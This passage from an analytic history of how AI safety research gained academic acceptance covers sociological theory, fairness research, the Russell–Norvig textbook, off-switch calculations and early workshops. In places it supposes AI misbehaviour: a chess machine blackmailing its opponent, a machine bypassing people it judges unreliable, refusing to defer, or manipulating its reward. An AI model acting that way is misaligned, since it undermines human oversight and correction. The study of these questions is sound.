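### Frickel and Gross's theory

The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treated attempts to change a field as something like social movements. By a scientific or intellectual movement they meant a collective effort to pursue a research programme that other scholars resist. If nobody resists, the group is just doing ordinary research. Drawing on both successes and failures, they offered four propositions:

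1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main tendencies of their field.
2. It is more likely to succeed when conditions give it access to key resources, such as jobs, research money and prestige.
3. It is more likely to succeed if it has places, such as laboratories, conferences and departments, where its members can stay in contact with possible recruits.
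4. Its success depends on whether its members frame their ideas in ways that fit the concerns of people already in the field.

AI safety fits all four views. Russell was the discontented professor, the 2015 grants and the Berkeley centre supplied money and posts, the Berkeley course brought students together, and the off-switch model provided the framing.

The theory also predicts that a centre with students will recruit more people than an open letter, since signing a letter involves no lasting contact with anyone. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists Russell's centre alongside the Asilomar AI Principles, which several thousand AI researchers signed after a 2017 conference. If Frickel and Gross are right, the centre should have produced more safety researchers than the principles did.

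The theory explicitly mentions high-status scholars only in its proposition about how movements begin. A famous professor can still help a movement succeed later, but his prestige is then only one of several useful resources. According to the theory, Russell should therefore have mattered more to the events of 2014 to 2016 than to the growth after 2022.

ChatGPT is harder to fit into the theory, since none of the propositions covers a sudden event outside the movement. It could count as a change in resources, because it created jobs and gave students a system to experiment on. But if the theory can explain ChatGPT this easily, it isn't much help in choosing between the four views. People who credit Russell can cite the first proposition, people who credit the funders can cite the second, and people who think universities accepted a tamer kind of safety research can cite the fourth.

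### Objections to the theory

The philosopher Daniel Little made a similar complaint in *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a post on his blog Understanding Society. He objected that Frickel and Gross mostly list conditions that make success more likely and say little about how particular institutions and networks bring it about. He also thought "general theory" was too grand a name for their account.

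In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed Frickel for MIRI, which had an obvious interest in how to change a field. Frickel said that the theory was still under development as a recipe for collective action by experts. He warned that single case studies tell us little about the broader conditions in which movements succeed, and he wanted explicit comparisons between fields. But he was confident about the theory's main assumption. He argued that ideas win when their champions organise, and that the belief that the best new ideas drive science is largely mistaken.

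A much larger study, *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science* (Cheng, Smith and colleagues, 2023), gives more weight to the ideas. It identified nearly 60,000 new scientific terms, followed them through 38 million articles, and estimated how many articles would use a term the following year, based on who was using it and which other terms appeared around it. When a term's authors were more prominent by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), about 5% more articles used the term. The figure was 25% for the same increase in how firmly a term belonged to an established research topic, and 53% for how consistently it appeared alongside the same other terms.

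These figures suggest that restating the worry in familiar mathematics mattered more than having a famous person do it. But the figures are only correlations, and Cheng and colleagues defined prominence as a central position in co-author networks, which is not the same as having written the textbook. They also counted words, so their method would treat every use of "value alignment" as a success, including the uses that Russell thinks miss the point.

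Cheng and colleagues also found that new ideas usually spread slowly at first and faster later. The gap between the assistance game paper in 2016 and the steep growth in safety papers after 2023 is therefore only weak evidence that the early work had no effect.

Eminent scholars can also hold a field back. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found that after eminent life scientists died prematurely, researchers who had not collaborated with them published more in the scientists' fields. According to a ProMarket article about the study, gatekeeping by such stars could still help a field when it is new. If AI works the same way, the eminent people who mattered most may have been the ones who left safety to others. Unlike in the cases studied, this changed during their lifetimes, when Hinton and Bengio changed their minds.

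### Fairness research as a comparison

Fairness research in machine learning is a good comparison of the kind Frickel wanted. It studies how to stop algorithms from treating people unjustly, for instance in lending or hiring. It looked marginal shortly before safety research began to enter universities, and it had to gain acceptance at the same conferences. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil left her job in 2011 to study such questions. She recalled in mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) that, as far as she knew, hardly anyone was thinking about them then.

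Fairness research did have a senior backer in Cynthia Dwork, who was already famous for a method of protecting privacy in databases. She took up the subject in 2011 and published a founding paper in 2012. Quanta Magazine's *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016) describes her as working to create a new field. In one of the 2012 paper's examples, the brightest students in a minority go into mathematics, while the brightest in the majority go into finance. A crude program that identifies bright students by whether they study finance will be right most of the time, because the majority is so much larger, but it will miss the bright students in the minority. Dwork's remedy was to require the program to treat similar people similarly, given some measure of how similar any two people are for the task. As with the off-switch model, a referee could check the mathematics without taking a position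 on the larger question, in this case racial justice. Dwork admitted that finding the right measure was extremely hard, since people don't agree on who is similar to whom.

The first workshop took place at NeurIPS in Montreal on 12 December 2014 (Hardt and Barocas 2014). Its organisers were much less eminent than Dwork, though Moritz Hardt had co-written her 2012 paper. They also had help from a 2014 White House report on big data, which had asked for more technical expertise to stop discrimination. NeurIPS's full announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, presents the workshop as an answer to that report. It included questions that machine learning researchers could work on, such as how to keep a classifier accurate while removing discriminatory bias.

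A little over three years later, in February 2018, the field held its own conference, now called FAccT, in New York. Its press release announced 17 peer-reviewed papers and more than 450 attendees. Solon Barocas, the general chair, was still an assistant professor. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main international society for computer scientists, took the conference on in 2019. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) reports that safety research had regular workshops and panels at the large AI conferences but no independent conference, despite endorsements from Russell and Bostrom. This difference doesn't prove that fairness research was better accepted, because lawyers and social scientists needed somewhere to publish with computer scientists, while safety researchers could aim for the main machine learning conferences.

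Hardt later became an associate professor at Berkeley and then a director at a Max Planck institute in Germany, according to SSRC's *Moritz Hardt*. So a researcher who became known partly for work on fairness could reach the top of academic computer science within about a decade.

Money helped, but the largest dedicated research programme came after the 2018 conference, which foundations, Google and Facebook helped fund. In 2020 the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon made the first awards from a joint programme. Each intended to contribute about $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). The NSF had already been funding fairness research for some time, but it did not begin its safety programme, which was about the same size as the joint programme, until 2023.

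The conference came to rely on sponsors. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) report in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* that sponsors paid $365,000 in 2022, nearly half of the conference's expenses, with 71% of this coming from companies. But the conference was secure enough to reject Google and Meta as sponsors that year.

Critics think the companies shaped the field. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, argue that industry money and jobs helped keep attention on data and models and away from politics. Their main example is a 2021 audit of a company's hiring software. The company paid for the research and agreed its scope with the researchers, and four of the eight authors worked there. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, reviewed 224 papers and also found an outsized focus on quantitative fairness at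 the expense of policy. But the 2014 workshop was already asking for formal definitions of fairness, so computer scientists may have made the field technical without encouragement from sponsors.

The history of fairness research also bears on whether a field accepts good ideas late or never. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) reviews earlier research on bias in educational and employment tests. Machine learning researchers later adopted definitions of fairness similar to some from that research, but other insights from it were largely overlooked.

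Fairness research shows that an AI field concerned with harm could organise quickly without a decade of public campaigning by someone like Russell. This counts against the claim that safety would never have won acceptance without him. It is weaker evidence against the claim that acceptance would have come later, because fairness research had two big advantages. Algorithms were already making decisions about people, and no one had to imagine a machine that didn't exist. Bo and colleagues write that safety and ethics both became formal fields from the mid-2010s, as organisations began to use AI in practice. If so, wider use of AI may have helped both fields, and safety would owe less to any of its champions than their supporters think.

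### What each view predicts

The four views lead us to expect different things, at least in their simplest forms.

| Main cause or change | Timing of growth | Topics studied | Authors' training and funding | Researchers' own accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's standing | Clear growth between 2016 and 2022, starting around Berkeley | Learning human objectives, at least early on | Students and collaborators of Russell's group; sceptical departments follow, with ordinary funding | Russell made the subject respectable |
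| Funders and outside organisations | Growth a few years after large grants, from 2015 | Topics in the funders' calls, including loss of control | People from effective altruism and training programmes, with private grants | Bostrom's book, a fellowship or a grant drew them in |
| Language models | Little growth before 2022, then a steep rise in many places at once | Experiments on language models | Machine learning researchers with no earlier link to safety; company and ordinary funding | ChatGPT or GPT-4 changed their minds |
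| A narrower or different kind of safety | Steady growth in older topics, or a jump when researchers adopt the new label | Robustness, verification and attacks on models | Established researchers with the same funding as before | They were doing this work already |

The steep rise after 2022 fits the language-model view best, but it doesn't rule out the others. Private funding grew in the same years, and some of the rise came from relabelling. Russell's defenders can also argue that his former students were ready to teach the newcomers. Growth before November 2022 is more useful for comparing the views, because the language-model view predicts very little of it.

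Three of the views would also predict a shortage of papers on assistance games, and such a shortage is consistent with the insider argument too. But it counts against the claim that Russell determined the form the field took.

Early authors from Berkeley can't settle the dispute between Russell and the funders either, because Open Philanthropy paid for most of Russell's centre. A professor elsewhere who took on safety students in 2018 with an ordinary government grant, and had no connection to effective altruism, would be much better evidence for Russell. But if she had published the same kind of work as robustness research in 2012, her case would support the view that only the label changed.

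Researchers disagree about how safety research developed, even though their own accounts seem like the most direct evidence. Roytburg and Miller trace it to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, say that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned their concerns into a technical agenda, and stress the influence of effective altruism. Bo and colleagues also begin with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but cite both *Human Compatible* and "Concrete Problems" for the field's early focus on alignment. Both accounts are short background sketches, and neither explains why any particular person joined the field. Frickel and Gross would expect a movement to tell stories about its origins that help its cause. Bengio's account is better evidence because it describes and dates his own change of mind.

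## The textbook before and after its fourth edition

As a co-author of the standard textbook, Russell could change one part of academic AI without persuading a referee or a hiring committee. The third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* came out in 2009 and the fourth in 2020, and Russell developed most of the beneficial AI agenda in between. ChatGPT was released two years after the fourth edition, so it could not have influenced either one.

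Comparing the two editions shows what Russell and his co-author, Peter Norvig, wanted students to learn, but not what they learned, since a university can adopt a book without any lecturer assigning its pages on safety.

### Risk at the back of the third edition

In the third edition, nearly everything about the dangers of AI was in the last twenty pages of the main text, which ran to more than 1,050 pages. Chapter 26, on philosophy, had a six-page section called "The Ethics and Risks of Developing Artificial Intelligence". According to *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* (2011), Russell and Norvig gave a paragraph or two to each of five risks, including unemployment and a loss of accountability, and three and a half pages to the sixth, that success in AI might mean the end of the human race.

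In 2009, Russell and Norvig described three ways this could happen. A system might misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that isn't happening and launches a counterattack. It might have the wrong objective, so that a machine told to minimise human suffering kills everyone, since dead people don't suffer. Or its learning might turn it into something its designers never intended. They considered this last danger the most serious, ahead of a badly chosen objective.

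Russell and Norvig relied on outsiders for remedies. They took from Yudkowsky the idea that designers should build in friendliness from the start and expect their own designs to have flaws. They argued against a fixed objective because a powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of the time would now be fighting to bring back slavery. In *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, MIRI was happy to see its work get mainstream exposure. Some outside organisations' ideas were therefore in the standard textbook about five years before Russell's campaign began, which supports the view that credits those organisations.

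But few students probably came across those ideas by accident. In the preface to the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig listed the major changes since 2003, none of which concerned risk. In the first chapter, they remarked that guaranteeing friendly AI was "also a concern" and promised to return to it in chapter 26.

Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* that the last section of the 1995 edition pointed to possible good and bad outcomes of AI but reached no firm conclusion. He says he became convinced in 2013 that the issue belonged in the mainstream, so the fourth edition was the first he wrote after making up his mind.

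### What the fourth edition added

Pearson publishes the fourth edition in a US and a Global version, which number some chapters differently.

| Material | Third edition | Fourth edition, US | Fourth edition, Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in the first chapter | Brief mentions | Sections 1.1 and 1.5 | Sections 1.1 and 1.5 |
| Unknown preferences | No section | Section 16.7 | Section 15.7 |
| Assistance games | None; the model dates from 2016 | Chapter 18 | Chapter 17 |
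| Inverse reinforcement learning | No section | Section 22.6 | Section 23.6 |
| Ethics and safety | Section 26.3 | Chapter 27 | Chapter 28 |

The passage students are most likely to see, "Beneficial machines", is in the first five pages, where the book defines AI. In it, Russell and Norvig (2020) write that the standard model, in which people give the machine a fixed objective, has been a useful guide but is "probably not the right model in the long run". Chess has a built-in objective, but someone has to choose the objective for a self-driving car. Safety alone won't do, because the safest car would never leave the garage. Someone has to decide how much risk a journey is worth, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should brake to keep its passenger comfortable.

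They also explain why AI researchers could ignore the problem for so long. In a laboratory or a simulation, a researcher who has chosen the wrong objective can reset the system and try again, but nobody can do that with a system already acting in the world. Even chess stops being harmless if the machine can act beyond the board. A machine whose only objective was winning might blackmail its opponent, or bribe the audience to make rustling noises while the opponent was thinking. Russell and Norvig insist that this behavior would follow logically from the objective and would not be insane.

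Later in the chapter they compare humanity's possible future with the position of gorillas, who have essentially no control over what happens to them now that a related species has become more intelligent. But people design AI systems, they argue, so machines taking control would be "the result of a design failure". Russell had been making this argument since 2014.

Zack Davis (2020), a blogger who posted long extracts from the new edition that September, noticed a change of voice. In 2009 Russell and Norvig had mostly reported what Good, Yudkowsky and others believed. In the new edition they made the argument themselves in the introductory chapter. A student could easily have taken the older passages as a survey of eccentric opinions, but the new ones are harder to read that way.

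The mathematics comes later in the book. In the US version, section 16.7, which had covered decision-theoretic expert systems, now covers unknown preferences. Assistance games, in which a machine helps a person whose goals it must learn, are in the chapter on decisions with several agents. Russell and Norvig worked on that chapter with Michael Wooldridge, who later chaired Stanford's 2026 panel. Inverse reinforcement learning shares a section with apprenticeship learning. Russell had been publishing on inverse reinforcement learning since 1998, but the 2009 edition had no section on it. Even he seems not to have treated it as something every AI student should know until it became part of an argument about safety.

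The ethics section in the closing chapters grew from six pages to about 19, judging by the contents of the Global version of *Artificial Intelligence*. That chapter also covers two difficulties for Russell's programme. People's preferences are hard to infer from their choices because the relationship between the two is complicated, and the preferences of a person or group may contradict one another.

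Pearson gave this little emphasis when it advertised the book to lecturers. Its description of the Global version of *Artificial Intelligence* lists the new features, starting with chapters on subjects such as probabilistic programming and deep learning and ending with "Safe AI", after privacy, fairness and the future of work. A lecturer who chose the book from this description would have been unlikely to guess that its authors now thought the field's usual way of designing machines was inadequate.

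### The deference calculation

The section on unknown preferences contains a small version of the Berkeley group's off-switch model. A robot called Robbie can book an expensive hotel room for a busy woman called Harriet or ask her first. Russell (2019) works through the same story with numbers in *Human Compatible*.

Let *u* be the value of the booking to Harriet. Robbie believes that *u* could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. He has three options:

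- If he books the room immediately, the expected value is the average of the range, which is 10.
- If he drops the plan, the value is 0.
- If he asks, there is a 40% chance that *u* is negative, in which case Harriet refuses and the value is 0. There is a 60% chance that *u* is positive, in which case she agrees, and the average value is 30. Asking is therefore worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Asking beats acting by 8 points because Harriet blocks the bad cases, which are a 40% chance of an average loss of 20.

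If Robbie's range ran from 0 to 100, there would be no bad cases to block. Acting and asking would both be worth 50, and he would have no reason to wait for an answer. More generally, for a belief spread evenly from −*a* to *b*, where *b* is the larger number, the gain from asking is *a*²/(2(*a* + *b*)). Halving the worst possible loss therefore cuts the gain to much less than half.

None of this needed new mathematics. The third edition already had a section on the value of information, where students learned that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Harriet's answer is free information, so a lecturer who already taught that material could add the safety example in a few minutes. According to the insider argument, this kind of restatement made the subject acceptable.

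### What the calculation assumes

The result assumes that Harriet always makes the choice that is best for her and that asking her has no downside in itself. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines what happens without the first assumption. Suppose Robbie thinks the hotel's value to Harriet is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, and so is 90% sure that she will like it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if she always answers correctly. If she gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time, whether by lying, deceiving herself or being misheard, Robbie does better to book without asking. The same calculation for the original example gives a limit of about 31%.

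| Robbie's belief about *u* | Acting | Asking | Gain from asking | Error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | About 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | About 1.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | No gain to cancel |

Robbie should ask Harriet as long as the interruption would annoy her by no more than the amount in the gain column, which is 8 points in the first case and half a point in the second.

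Russell discusses both complications and thinks the robot behaves correctly in each. Harriet's time is valuable, so Robbie should not pester her about things he is nearly sure of. And if Robbie is a self-driving car and Harriet is a naughty two-year-old, he should not let her switch him off on the freeway. Hardly anyone would disagree about the two-year-old, but the machine's estimate of how reliable people are could be wrong too, and a machine that underestimated them would have a reason to bypass competent adults.

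In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out the trade-off for a person who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *u* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the gain from asking is *σ*² × *S* − |*μ*| × *C*, where *S* measures how sharply the person's choices respond to the true value and *C* is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the robot's expected loss if someone pressed the switch at random. The robot therefore has more reason to ask when it is very uncertain and the person chooses well, and less when it strongly favours one option.

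Harriet therefore has the least protection when Robbie is confident and wrong. In Russell's example, Harriet values a paperclip at 12 cents, but Robbie starts out certain that the value is between 25 and 75 cents. As he watches her, he becomes increasingly sure that it is 25 cents, and eventually stops asking. Russell says designers should never rule out any preference in advance. He admits that this is difficult in practice, and in 2019 he knew of no working robot of this kind.

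Neth adds that the machine has to value information. A machine designed to be especially careful about worst cases can rationally prefer not to ask, because the answer might mislead it. The standard theorem also assumes that the machine is certain it will update its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Exact updating is too hard to compute in general, so a real machine would have to approximate, and Neth argues that any chance of updating wrongly can make it rational to refuse free information in some situations. These are objections to the guarantee that uncertain machines will defer. Such machines might still usually defer, which would be worth having.

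### "If and only if"

In chapter 1, Russell and Norvig state a stronger result than they later derive. They write that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective". When Davis posted the passage, one reader objected that this was plainly false of machines in general. A designer could reward a machine for being switched off, and it would then let people do so however certain it was about everything else.

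Another reader replied that the statement does hold for the model in section 16.7, where Robbie's only reason to wait is what he can learn from Harriet. If so, the mathematics is correct, but the sentence in the introduction should have been about that model. This reply seems right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also had a good reason not to rely on a reward for being switched off, because they wanted a robot that would neither resist the switch nor try to press it itself. They noted that earlier work on adjusting a machine's objective had at best made the machine indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

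The "if" half is also imprecise, even within the model. If Robbie believes that *u* is between 20 and 60, he is uncertain about what Harriet wants, but he gains nothing by asking, because she would agree in every case. To gain from asking, he has to be unsure whether the booking is good or bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state this condition correctly in their theorem, along with the requirement that the person be rational. A student who remembered only the sentence from chapter 1 would think that uncertainty is always enough to make a machine safe to switch off, and that nothing else could make it safe to switch off.

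### The other chapters

Russell and Norvig acknowledge that little of the book follows their own advice. They write that because nearly all AI research has used the standard model, "almost all of the technical material in this edition reflects that intellectual framework". They describe the exceptions as "some early results". The sections on unknown preferences and inverse reinforcement learning total about seven pages in the US edition, and assistance games share a chapter with the rest of game theory. Students therefore spend most of the course learning to build machines with fixed objectives, after reading in the first chapter that such machines are probably a mistake.

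The fourth edition partly reflects the state of the field in 2020, because a survey textbook has to describe the research that exists. Six years after Russell began his campaign, and four years after his centre opened, the two people with the most control over the standard textbook could not find enough work in the new framework to rebuild the book around it. Pearson now says that ethics and safety are "integrated throughout" the US version of *Artificial Intelligence*. That overstates the change, because Russell had compared alignment to containment in fusion research, and by that standard it should have changed the chapters on search, planning and learning too.

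The fourth edition is therefore good evidence that Russell put his argument in front of students, but it does little to show that other researchers had adopted his approach. Norvig and several well-known contributors were willing to have their names on the book, which suggests some acceptance, but a contributor who writes about deep learning doesn't have to agree with chapter 1.

### Adoption and teaching

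The usual measure of the book's reach is the number of universities that use it. In the preface to the third edition, Russell and Norvig mentioned a list of over 1,000 schools. The figure rose to 1,200 by 2011 and to 1,300 in 118 countries by the time of *Human Compatible*. Chatham House's *Dr Stuart Russell* gives over 1,400 in 128 countries, and Pearson's latest figure is more than 1,500.

These numbers show that the book is popular, but they are a poor measure of support for its argument about safety. The count was already above 1,000 when the discussion of risk was at the back of the book. The third edition listed schools that "have used the book", and such a list can only get longer, even if some schools switch to another text. A university with one small seminar also counts the same as Berkeley, where Russell's own AI course grew from 25 students in 1990 to over 900 by 2019.

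A course can also adopt the book without teaching all of it. Russell and Norvig estimated that each of the third edition's 27 chapters needed about a week of lectures, so the whole book would take two semesters, and they suggested that one-semester courses choose the chapters that suited them. The fourth edition is no shorter. In a one-semester course, "Beneficial machines" has a good chance of being assigned because it is in chapter 1, where nearly every course starts. The deference calculation is at the end of its chapter, so a lecturer who is running late will be tempted to skip it. The chapter on ethics and safety is near the end of the book, as its predecessor was, and is probably the easiest to drop.

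A published syllabus is better evidence of what a course teaches than an adoption figure, but its value depends on the topics it lists. A syllabus that lists chapter 1 followed by search, logic and machine learning shows that the university has adopted the book, but not whether students heard about uncertain objectives. If the sections on unknown preferences or assistance games are listed, the lecturer meant to teach the argument. A homework problem about Robbie and the hotel would be stronger evidence, because students would have had to work through it.

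Davis drew a much bolder conclusion from the fourth edition. He wrote in 2020 that everyone who took a computer science degree from then on would know there was a problem, and that if there had been a marketing war to make AI risk legitimate, his side had won it. He wanted people worried about AI to stop treating the movement's reputation as a reason to avoid awkward subjects. He listed some likely replies, including that many influential thinkers still dismissed the problem, and that caution might be why his side had won.

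Davis was right that something had changed. A student who raised the subject with a sceptical supervisor in 2020 could point to the first chapter of the book the supervisor probably taught from. But many computer science students never take an AI course, and those who do may use another book or skip the passage. People had also claimed similar progress before. When *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* appeared in 2011, a commenter called the third edition's few pages on risk the biggest boost to the legitimacy of friendly AI they could think of. Three years later Russell was still complaining that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes worked on the subject seriously.

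Even if the new chapter did persuade students, its effect would be hard to separate from that of language models. An American undergraduate who read it in autumn 2020, in their second year, would have been ready to start a doctorate in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The number of safety papers then rose steeply, but it might have done so even if students had only used chatbots and never read Russell and Norvig. It would help to compare students from departments that taught the new sections with students from similar departments that didn't, especially if the comparison covered 2021 and 2022.

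Other textbooks could take AI's effects seriously without following Russell. A competing introduction to AI added a chapter on social impact in its third edition, and a section on the subject in every chapter. Its readers can learn much about AI's harms without encountering Russell's idea that machines should be uncertain about what people want. This fits the view that universities accepted a broader kind of safety than Russell proposed, or a different one.

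Dedicated courses are a stronger sign of acceptance than a few sections in a general textbook, because a department has to find a lecturer and a place in the timetable for them. Berkeley, Russell's own university, ran a graduate course on human-compatible AI in 2016, four years before the fourth edition's new introductory chapter.

By 2025 such courses also had a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2025). The established academic press CRC published it, presumably because it expected lecturers to want one. But Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, so the book may owe as much to the network of outside organisations as to demand from universities. It is free to download, so a lecturer can easily build a course around it, and a student reading group can use it without any department's approval.

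## Workshops at the major AI conferences

For a doctoral student who took Berkeley's course on human-compatible AI in 2016, the easiest place to present her own work was a workshop, a meeting of a day or two attached to a large conference. If the organisers accepted her paper, she had a reviewed publication and an afternoon with the few people who worked on the same problem. Organisers choose their own reviewers, so she didn't have to convince a sceptical referee that the subject was worth studying. SafeAI's *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* invited position papers and talk proposals as well as full technical papers for a 2020 workshop.

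Workshops are weak evidence that a field has accepted a subject, because they are fairly easy to get approved. The NIPS (2016) programme lists about 50, including one on crowdsourcing and one on mapping the brain's wiring. Workshops are better evidence of who was trying to build up safety research and what they thought it was.

### Toby Walsh's workshops at AAAI

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, edited the papers from AI and Ethics, a workshop at the AAAI conference in Austin on 25 January 2015, three weeks after the Puerto Rico meeting. The *AAAI Workshop* page of dblp, an online computer science bibliography, lists 14 papers, none by Russell. Judging by the titles, about five concerned the goals of advanced machines, and people connected with MIRI, Bostrom's institute or the Future of Life Institute wrote most of those. One was "Corrigibility", by Soares,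 Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky, on machines that let people correct them. Other authors asked whether a system may lie to persuade someone, or how to teach ethics with science fiction. People connected with the outside organisations had therefore contributed papers to an AAAI workshop before Russell helped to run one.

The following year, the workshop moved to Phoenix under the name AI, Ethics, and Society, with Russell as one of seven editors. rankdblp, another index, lists 11 papers for the workshop. The Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) gives a tentative schedule in which Russell speaks on value alignment and joins the closing panel. But *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights* (Conn, 2016) names eleven of the afternoon's speakers and seven panellists, and Russell is not among them. He may have had little involvement beyond being listed as an editor, although he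 and Norvig received an award for their textbook at the same conference. The afternoon session took up half the day, and all its speakers held grants from the Future of Life Institute.

Walsh himself gave the most contested talk, "Why the Technological Singularity May Never Happen". He pointed out that people know far more than they used to but are no better at learning, since a new language is as hard to learn as ever. If people can't teach themselves to learn faster, he saw no reason to assume that machines will. He also argued that machines could keep improving without an intelligence explosion. For example, if the first improvement is worth 1 unit and each later one is worth half the one before, the total never passes 2 units. Walsh did expect superintelligent systems of some kind, and he worried about weapons and jobs.

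Members of the audience argued with Walsh during and after his talk. Tegmark got a laugh by pointing out that the two sides were consistent, since Walsh was saying an intelligence explosion might not happen and the audience was saying it might. The AAAI's panel had shared Walsh's doubts in 2009, but at this AAAI event he was outnumbered. However, people who choose to spend a Saturday discussing the future of AI are not a representative sample of the field.

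Russell was not on the organising committee for the third workshop, in San Francisco in February 2017, but his ideas were more prominent there. According to AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society*, his group presented the off-switch model, and the day ended with a panel titled "Value Alignment: what and how?". Russell sat on the panel with Vincent Conitzer, who had won one of the 2015 grants, and the roboticist Matthias Scheutz. Just before it, Scheutz and two colleagues had presented a paper on what would keep value-aligned systems accountable.

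In February 2018, AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery started a full conference on AI, ethics and society in New Orleans. Its reviewers accepted 61 of 162 submissions, according to AAAI/ACM (2019). The papers listed by rankdblp include work on auditing opaque models, the ethics of dialogue systems and who owns what a machine creates. So the first permanent venue to follow from these workshops covered AI ethics at least as much as safety.

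### Reliable machine learning and aligned AI

Younger researchers ran a separate workshop series at the machine learning conferences. Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, held the first Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild workshop in New York in June 2016. *CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016), a call for papers, announced a second one for NIPS in Barcelona that December. His co-organisers were Percy Liang of Stanford, Adrian Weller of Cambridge, David Duvenaud of Toronto and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley, the first author of the assistance game paper. Open Philanthropy, CSER and another Cambridge research centre sponsored the Barcelona workshop.

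Steinhardt asked for papers on five subjects. Four were ordinary engineering concerns:

- robustness to unfamiliar or hostile inputs;
- awareness of a system's own limits;
- adaptation to change;
- monitoring.

The fifth was value learning, where he asked how a system should act "given uncertainty about its value function". This is Russell's central question in slightly different words. The organisers mentioned only the other four in the description that NIPS printed, which they may have written earlier. That description fits the day better, because only one of the twelve scheduled talks, by Anca Dragan of Berkeley, was about objectives. The other speakers covered topics such as tests for machine learning products, bugs that attackers can exploit, and an aircraft collision avoidance system.

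CSER counted 29 papers and described them all as AI safety. It valued such workshops because they "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers a place to publish. At Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, embedding safety seems to have meant bringing a few people worried about losing control of AI into a meeting on reliability. The Puerto Rico meeting had worked in much the same way.

The next workshop, at NIPS in December 2017, was much closer to Russell's programme. Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Duvenaud, Dragan and David Krueger organised it. *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, by Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues, compared a misaligned machine to a human employee or agent with the wrong incentives, a familiar problem in economics. It named three challenges in value alignment: learning rewards that reflect human preferences, engineering reliable systems, and coping with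 the limited rationality and incomplete information of both machines and users. The first and last come directly from the beneficial AI agenda.

Leike's *Learning Reward Functions* (2017) and Evans's *Machine Learning for Human Deliberative Judgment* (2017) were talks on learning what people want. Goodfellow's *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI* (2017) dealt with hostile inputs, as did *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, his 2016 talk at the reliability workshop. If the two talks were as similar as their titles suggest, the same research came to count as alignment research because it was presented at a different workshop, as people who hold the fourth view would expect.

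### The safety papers of NIPS 2016

At the end of 2016, Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, listed six NIPS papers that she thought relevant to long-term safety in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016). She put four of them under inverse reinforcement learning, so Russell's agenda was apparently already dominating the subject. She called the method promising but hoped for "more varied safety material" the next year.

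But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which Steinhardt co-wrote, had already set out another agenda of five problems in June. Most of the six papers fit that agenda about as well as they fit Russell's.

| Subject of the paper | Where it appeared | Krakovna's heading | Closest of the five "concrete problems" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | Main conference | Inverse reinforcement learning | Avoiding side effects |
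| Learning rewards from limited human feedback | Deep reinforcement learning workshop | Inverse reinforcement learning | Supervising a system when checking is costly |
| Machines that might manipulate how they learn their reward | Reliability workshop | Inverse reinforcement learning | Reward hacking |
| Drawbacks of making robots compliant | Reliability workshop | Inverse reinforcement learning | None |
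| Exploring without getting into irreversible situations | Main conference | Safe exploration | Safe exploration |
| Remembering which situations lead to catastrophe | Reliability workshop | Safe exploration | Safe exploration |

The second paper, by Chelsea Finn and colleagues, is the clearest case. Krakovna listed it under inverse reinforcement learning because it used a similar technique, but she described its problem as scalable oversight, a term from "Concrete Problems". Counting papers by method rather than by problem therefore makes Russell's influence look larger.

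Three of the four papers had an author from Russell's centre. Russell co-wrote the papers on assistance games and compliant robots, and Pieter Abbeel, one of the centre's first investigators, co-wrote the paper with Finn. The fourth was by Jan Leike and Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's institute. Krakovna chose just three of the 29 papers from the reliability workshop. In late 2016, Russell's agenda thus accounted for a large share of a tiny literature, mainly because his own group was writing it. This fits the claim that he gave the field its first respectable problems, but it doesn't show that researchers elsewhere had taken them up.

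### Workshops run by safety engineers

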